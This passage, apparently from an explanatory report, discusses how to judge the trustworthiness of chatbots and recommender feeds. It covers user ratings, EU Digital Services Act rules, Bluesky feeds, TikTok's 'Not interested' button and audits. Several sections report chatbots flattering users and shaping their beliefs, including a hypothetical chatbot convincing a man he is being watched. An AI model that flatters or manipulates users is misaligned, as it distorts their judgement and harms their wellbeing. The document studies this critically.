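People also reject systems that would serve them well, as some did with the NHS COVID-19 app. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that a label alone can lower quality ratings. They gave 801 participants replies written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written the reply. Participants who believed this rated the quality of the same replies about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to ask the same adviser again.

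Moral trust differed even more, by about 1.1 points, but that is less clearly a mistake. Many philosophers would say that a program, unlike a person, can't have goodwill towards the reader.

Flattery made participants feel more in the right and less willing to apologise, and labelling a reply as written by a person or an AI had no detectable effect on this influence. Participants' lower opinion of AI reduced its ratings by roughly half a point to a point but did not protect them from its bad advice. An operator could raise a chatbot's ratings by hiding that it is a chatbot, without making it more trustworthy.

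First impressions can also underrate a system. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found the cold versions of the chatbot less engaging than the warm ones at first, but came to like them more over the month. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout. An operator that relied on engagement ratings from the first session would have undervalued the cold versions.

### Is the user the proper judge?

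One objection to judging systems by outside standards, such as users' health, sleep or savings, is that it is paternalistic, even though these mistakes might seem to justify it. The saver knows what she cares about and will live with the results. Someone else's idea of her welfare may leave out her opposition to the arms trade, and an operator that claims to know what is good for her can use that claim to excuse whatever it wanted to do anyway.

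It is also hard for operators to set one standard for everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this, even though their study is about how users go wrong. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering her, even if it has good intentions. They also do not regard all deference as a problem, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide.

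Erickson gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for tips on vapes. Putting her health first might mean refusing, but Erickson would let a chatbot give her the information along with a warning about the risks, as a responsible adviser would. Erickson would reserve refusal for more extreme cases, and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate, and whether it falls on anyone else.

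The opposing argument is that a system cannot be certified by judgements it helped to form. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his neighbours are watching him. If the operator then asks him whether the chatbot has been useful, he will say that it opened his eyes, so the harm itself leads him to rate it highly.

Less dramatic influences can also affect people's judgement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using the warm versions for a month raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points out of 100, and made them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. A single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in AI companions a month later. If regular users of a companion chatbot say they want more of it, the operator can't assume they would have wanted this anyway.

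Taken strictly, this argument would disqualify too many judgements. A good piano teacher also shapes her pupils' idea of good playing, and we do not ignore their praise for that reason. Whether their praise counts depends on how she shaped that idea. Her pupils can listen to other pianists and talk to other teachers, and their opinion of her will probably survive the comparison, whereas the man's opinion of the chatbot depends on a false belief about his neighbours.

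This suggests a rough division of labour in which other people correct a user's factual mistakes without overruling her values. For example, somebody can show the saver what each fund is likely to earn and let her decide how much return to give up for her principles. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages can be judged by their own standards, which they had failed to meet.

The division works less well in conversations about other people. "Your partner is a narcissist" is partly a factual claim and partly a moral verdict, and Sharma and colleagues admit that such judgements can fall under either heading. They also found the most potential for disempowerment in conversations about relationships. In an acute crisis, as they say, a user's immediate safety should come before her empowerment.

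### Ratings given later

If users' ratings are unreliable right after a conversation, an operator could ask for them later. The woman who quarrelled with her sister on a chatbot's advice may see that advice differently after a month. Claude users who regretted their messages gave low ratings, which suggests that delayed ratings would reveal some mistakes. They would still miss false beliefs that users continue to hold.

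In Kirk and colleagues' study, first-session ratings exaggerated the appeal of the warm chatbots, whose lead had shrunk by more than half by the twentieth session. But they still led by 4 points, despite having no detectable benefit for users' wellbeing. An operator that used the later ratings to choose a version would therefore still have chosen a warm one.

Users' ratings also change over time for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had survey information about the user, and others had neither. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalised. An operator that added a memory feature and asked users about it a week later could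 therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of the feature.

### Ratings given with more information

An operator could also tell users what they didn't know before asking for a rating. The hotel guest would learn about the cheaper hotel and the payment, and someone who had described a quarrel would see how it might look to the other person. If the guest's rating fell from 9 to 5, her first rating had depended on her not knowing these things.

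This respects the user's authority, since she still makes the judgement. Cheng and colleagues expect that people may like flattery less once they can see it, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Their live experiment almost tested this. At the end, they told participants whether the chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them, but they did not collect a second set of ratings, which would have shown how much difference the information made.

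However, the operator has an interest in which information is chosen, so an independent researcher would be a better source. Information may also fail to help the people who most need it. Some Claude users believed they were being persecuted and took every new fact as further proof, so a correction might only have convinced them that the researcher was part of the plot.

### Ratings given after a break

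Comparing users with people who stop using the system avoids some of these problems. Researchers could pay 2,000 volunteers and randomly choose half of them to give up the video feed for a month. They could then compare how well the two groups slept, and ask those who had stopped whether they wanted the feed back. These people would be judging it with some distance and recent experience of life without it.

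Kirk and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 1,506 other people, who talked to the chatbot once and took another survey a month later. People who had talked to it daily about personal and emotional matters were in no better emotional health than those who had talked to it once. Oddly, people who had discussed politics every day were in slightly better emotional health. The researchers had not assigned people at random to daily or single use, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But without such a comparison, daily users might easily have believed that their emotional conversations were helping.

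A break has to be long enough for habits to fade, because people who miss a chatbot in the first week may be suffering from the attachment it created. A break also compares using the system with using no system, while the operator usually wants to compare two versions. For some systems, a break would be useless as a test. A commuter who gave up the only ride-matching app in her city for a month would be glad to have it back because she needs it, whether or not its fares are fair.

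## Designing for trustworthiness: choice, feedback and removing conflicts

Cen and colleagues recommend two changes to bring a platform closer to κ-trustworthiness, their condition that users do well enough without having to outwit the algorithm. The platform could offer several algorithms and let users choose among them, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. It could also give users an easy way to say what they think of the recommendations, and act on that feedback.

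### Lowering the gain from strategic behaviour

A user behaves strategically when the gain exceeds the effort. Both recommendations reduce the gain, whereas banning second accounts would only increase the effort.

The film user who likes eight of ten horror films and two of ten comedies got a payoff of 0.5 per film for honest clicking, and 0.78 if she ignored the two comedies she likes. Suppose the platform adds a menu with a horror feed, which still shows a random film 5% of the time. She can now choose horror, click on everything she likes, and get slightly more than 0.78, so she no longer has a reason to pretend she dislikes all comedies. If she can also press a button to remove the two horror films she dislikes, her payoff rises to about 0.98. Each press also shows the platform that her tastes differ from those of its standard horror fan.

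Choice also helps people whose wishes change. The user who was sometimes in the mood for comedy and sometimes for drama got at most ¼ on average, by using the platform in only one of her moods. With separate comedy and drama feeds, she gets ½ in either mood. Cen and colleagues argue that letting her choose is more reliable than trying to predict her mood.

One person interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) watched horror during the day but found it awful at night. A separate evening feed would suit this person, but a button that removed all horror would not.

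### Can an extra feed do harm?

Cen and colleagues say that offering several algorithms guarantees users a payoff at least as high as offering one, because anyone who dislikes a new feed can ignore it. The guarantee holds if a user always picks the feed that serves her best in the long run, but it may fail if she picks the most tempting one.

Consider again the woman whose payoff is 2 if she stops watching at midnight and −2 if she stays up until 2 a.m. Suppose the platform has a single, calm feed, which she turns off at midnight. It then adds a tempting feed that keeps her up until 2 a.m. If she opens the tempting feed on a fraction p of nights, her average payoff is

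2(1−p) − 2p = 2 − 4p.

She is worse off than before if she ever opens it, and if she opens it every other night, her average payoff is zero.

If the platform had started with the tempting feed and added the calm one, she would have gone from −2 to 2 − 4p, an improvement if she ever uses the calm feed. The guarantee therefore fails for her only when the new feed is the more tempting one. An operator whose main feed already keeps people up at night takes little risk by adding a calmer alternative.

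When she chooses also matters. At noon she would probably pick the calm feed for that evening, but at 10 p.m. she might not. Cen and colleagues would let users choose again at every step, which suits changing moods but also means they could give in to temptation each time. An operator could instead let her lock in her choice until the next day.

### Recommender choice in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users some choice. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means one that is not personalised (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Article 27 gives users rights to control recommender systems, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative designs known as dark patterns (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

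Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) sued their owner, Meta. The group said that people who chose the unprofiled feed also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, and that Meta had an interest in steering them towards the feed where it could show the most targeted advertisements. These practices undermine the guarantee about choice, which assumes that the alternatives stay available and that people lose nothing by choosing them.

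In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice of feed easy to find and to keep it in force after a user closes the app. The court said that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". According to Fabbri, Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026 and lost an appeal in March. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, but for now the apps still keep a Dutch user's choice of feed.

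There is little evidence on how often people switch to a feed without profiling. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into this and other questions. Nearly a year later, Fabbri still treated it as an open question whether users would take advantage of more control. Low uptake would also be hard to interpret, because people might prefer the profiled feed or might never have found the setting.

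The Dutch case could help tell these explanations apart. Meta kept about 4% of users on the old design until at least mid-March 2026 while it fixed bugs. If it chose them more or less at random, it could compare their use of the unprofiled feed with everyone else's. A large difference would show that the old design had suppressed demand. The rule would serve the no-gain clause of κ-trustworthiness if users who switched also stopped guarding their clicks because they no longer feared what the algorithm would learn.

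The European Commission is seeking design changes as well as user choice. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of Digital Services Act*, TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks at night and adapting its recommender. In November 2026, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* added that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health. Under both findings, which are not final, the operator is responsible for a tempting feed even if it offers alternatives.

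### Feeds made by other people

Users have far more choice on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can build and share a feed. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 of these custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two developers of feed-building tools.

Most of the feeds have almost no audience. Only 49,069 had received a "like", with a median of three likes among those, and only 121 had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of the feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts. These figures understate use, because Bluesky does not reveal who views a feed or pins it to their home screen. Even so, the number of feeds is a poor measure of how much useful choice people have.

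This is partly because feed makers are unpaid hobbyists who get little feedback and cannot see detailed data on how people use their feeds. Most feeds collect posts that contain certain keywords, so they may compete poorly with a recommender that learns from a user's behavior.

Outside feeds give their operators the kind of reason to be trustworthy that Hardin describes, provided good alternatives exist. A user can drop a feed that serves her badly without leaving her friends on the network, so the operator has more to lose by exploiting her. Researchers could test this by checking whether people leave a popular feed after its operator fills it with advertisements. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users compare feeds from different algorithms side by side, which would make it easier to notice when a feed gets worse.

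### Feeds described in words

A user whose tastes fit none of a platform's models could also describe the feed she wants, and a language model could select posts to match. But people leave a lot out of such descriptions. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she can tolerate.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like, then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of improving the description. One group answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would be useful or unwelcome. The other group received similar instructions but revised the description alone. The researchers then built feeds of real Bluesky posts from the descriptions.

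In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview to the one based on their original description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. People who had worked alone were split almost evenly, so the interview seems to help. Participants judged the feeds soon after describing them, so it is unclear whether they would still want them a month later.

Many people won't want to sit through an interview. *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes that users often do not want to express their preferences at all. *PILOT* (2025) reports two studies of another tool for building Bluesky feeds. It found that quick reactions suited people while they were browsing, while written instructions suited more deliberate planning. People also needed to see what the system had recorded about them and check what effect those records had.

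Described feeds serve κ-trustworthiness by reducing misspecification. They have worked if, some weeks after they are introduced, people with unusual tastes are getting more of what they want and have stopped skipping things they enjoy.

### Do "Not interested" buttons work?

Many platforms let users reject a recommendation, but many users doubt that this has any effect. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's button for rejecting videos by running automated accounts in the mobile app. The researchers had one account watch cooking videos, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and had the new accounts respond in different ways to the next 200 videos.

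Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In 15 further runs, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not interested" button reduced the topic's share of the feed more than skipping did in ten and about equally in five.

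The accounts that used the button watched each video before rejecting it. This is encouraging for the woman who skips a cooking video she would enjoy because she fears getting twenty more. She has less reason to skip it because she can watch it and then press the button. But she still has to say something untrue, since she was interested in that video and just didn't want more like it. A button labelled "Fewer like this" would let her answer honestly.

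The button takes more effort to use than it needs to, because it is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. Its effect can also wear off. When accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned in 11 of the 15 runs where they had only skipped it and in 5 of the 15 where they had used the button. That suits someone who has rediscovered cooking, but someone trying to give up gambling could undo weeks of pressing the button in a single weak evening, so she may need a block that lasts until she removes it.

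The results come from automated accounts that rejected one topic with perfect consistency. Kaplan and colleagues point out that real users may find even a measurable reduction disappointing. An operator could test this by asking people, two weeks after they press the button, whether they now see less of what they rejected. If the button helps satisfy the no-gain clause, people who know about it should also skip strategically less often than people who don't.

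### Ranking by survey answers

Buttons help only the people who press them, whereas predicted survey answers can improve the ranking for everyone. Let c be the predicted probability that a user will click on a post, and s the predicted probability that she will call it worth her time. A simple score is

w·c + (1−w)·s,

where w is the weight on clicks. Suppose a prank video has c = 0.6 and s = 0.3, while a cooking video has c = 0.4 and s = 0.8. The prank video ranks first if w is above about 0.71, and otherwise the cooking video does. An operator can therefore collect survey answers diligently and still give them too little weight to change anything.

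Clicks and stated preferences seem to contain different information. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of records from a news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Users' stated preferences matched their clicks better than chance would, but covered only some of the categories they clicked on most.

Milli and colleagues did not test whether such a ranking makes people better off. Their re-ranking by users' answers covered only tweets that participants had already rated, so they could not observe whether people would become more satisfied with Twitter or use it less.

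An operator could test this by randomly assigning users to the old or new ranking for three months. Suppose that under the new ranking, average viewing is 52 minutes a day instead of 60, 60% of people instead of 50% say they spent about the right amount of time on the app, and equally many people in each group still use it at the end. An operator that looked only at minutes would cancel the new ranking, although users seem better off with it.

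Such a trial should measure success with a different question from the one used in ranking. Otherwise the system may only get better at drawing favorable answers to that question, much as chatbots trained on approval can learn to flatter. The researchers should also survey people who left. Ranking by answers helps satisfy the minimum-payoff clause of κ-trustworthiness, provided that the payoff reflects what users value on reflection.

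### Separating design from commercial goals

None of these tools changes the operator's incentives. A company that profits from late-night viewing can add a calm feed and put it where few people will look. Lange argues that correcting a system's behaviour can leave the conflict of interest intact, because the same company will make the next decision for the same reasons.

Lange therefore recommends that the company separate its engagement team from the team that designs and trains an AI assistant, record the basis for each decision, and make particular people answerable for it. These measures serve the duty of loyalty, which concerns the reasons behind a decision rather than its results. Lange bases this recommendation on practice in other fiduciary professions, not on trials in technology companies. Separation could easily be a formality. If both teams report to an executive whose bonus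 depends on viewing time, the design team will know that it is expected to increase viewing time.

The records would help a reviewer judge whether the separation was real. Suppose that in one year the design team tested 40 changes that users judged better for them but that reduced viewing time. If the company adopted 25 of them, the team seems to have had some independence. If it adopted two, the company was probably still basing its decisions on engagement. The reviewer would also have to check that the team had not stopped proposing changes it expected the company to reject.

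### Outside review

Lange also recommends that independent reviewers check training and evaluation against criteria based on users' interests, and that the company justify in writing any choice that puts engagement first. For an AI companion, the reviewers might ask whether the company rewards the chatbot for prolonging a conversation after the user says goodnight.

The DSA already requires very large platforms to have annual independent audits, and the early results show how little an audit can establish. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mostly checked whether controls existed, not how much they changed what users saw. For Facebook and Instagram, the accounting firm EY reported that the recommender options were "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court later found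 that, in important parts of both apps, they were not. (The audits covered a period that ended in June 2024, so the apps may have changed in between.)

KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not get enough evidence to determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube passed with a general statement that its options influenced recommendations. An operator might reasonably conclude that a less thorough auditor is better for it, especially since auditors may depend financially on the companies they examine.

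Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. A regulator could also test the auditors by having a platform secretly disable the "Not interested" button for some test accounts and seeing whether the auditors notice. Audits can support several accounts of trustworthiness, because auditors can check promises, conflicts of interest and users' payoffs, but they have to know which of these they are looking for.

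### Paying without advertising

A company can remove one conflict by charging users instead of advertisers. Suppose a woman watches a video feed for two hours after midnight on 20 nights a month, and those hours harm her. If advertising earns the operator $0.10 an hour, it makes $4 a month from them. If she instead pays $8 a month for a feed without advertisements, those hours earn the operator nothing directly. In Hardin's terms, the operator then has less to gain by exploiting her and more to lose if she cancels.

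The conflict may not disappear completely. If the late nights raise the chance that she renews from 80% to 85%, they are still worth $0.40 a month to the operator. Changing the source of income also does not stop chatbots from flattering users because, as Lange notes, flattery arises wherever companies train models on human ratings. And many people cannot afford to pay for every service they use, so the protection might go mainly to those with more money.

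Using less data to personalise advertisements is a more limited step. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) says Meta would let EU users share less data and see less personalised advertising from January 2026. This may protect their privacy, but Meta still earns money by showing them advertisements, so it benefits when they stay longer.

An operator could test whether a paid subscription makes a feed more trustworthy by giving a year's subscription to a random selection of its free users. It could then compare them with the remaining free users on what they see at one in the morning, when they stop watching, and how they judge the service the next day. If both groups stay up equally late, the subscription has removed the advertisements without changing the feed that the company designed to sell advertising.
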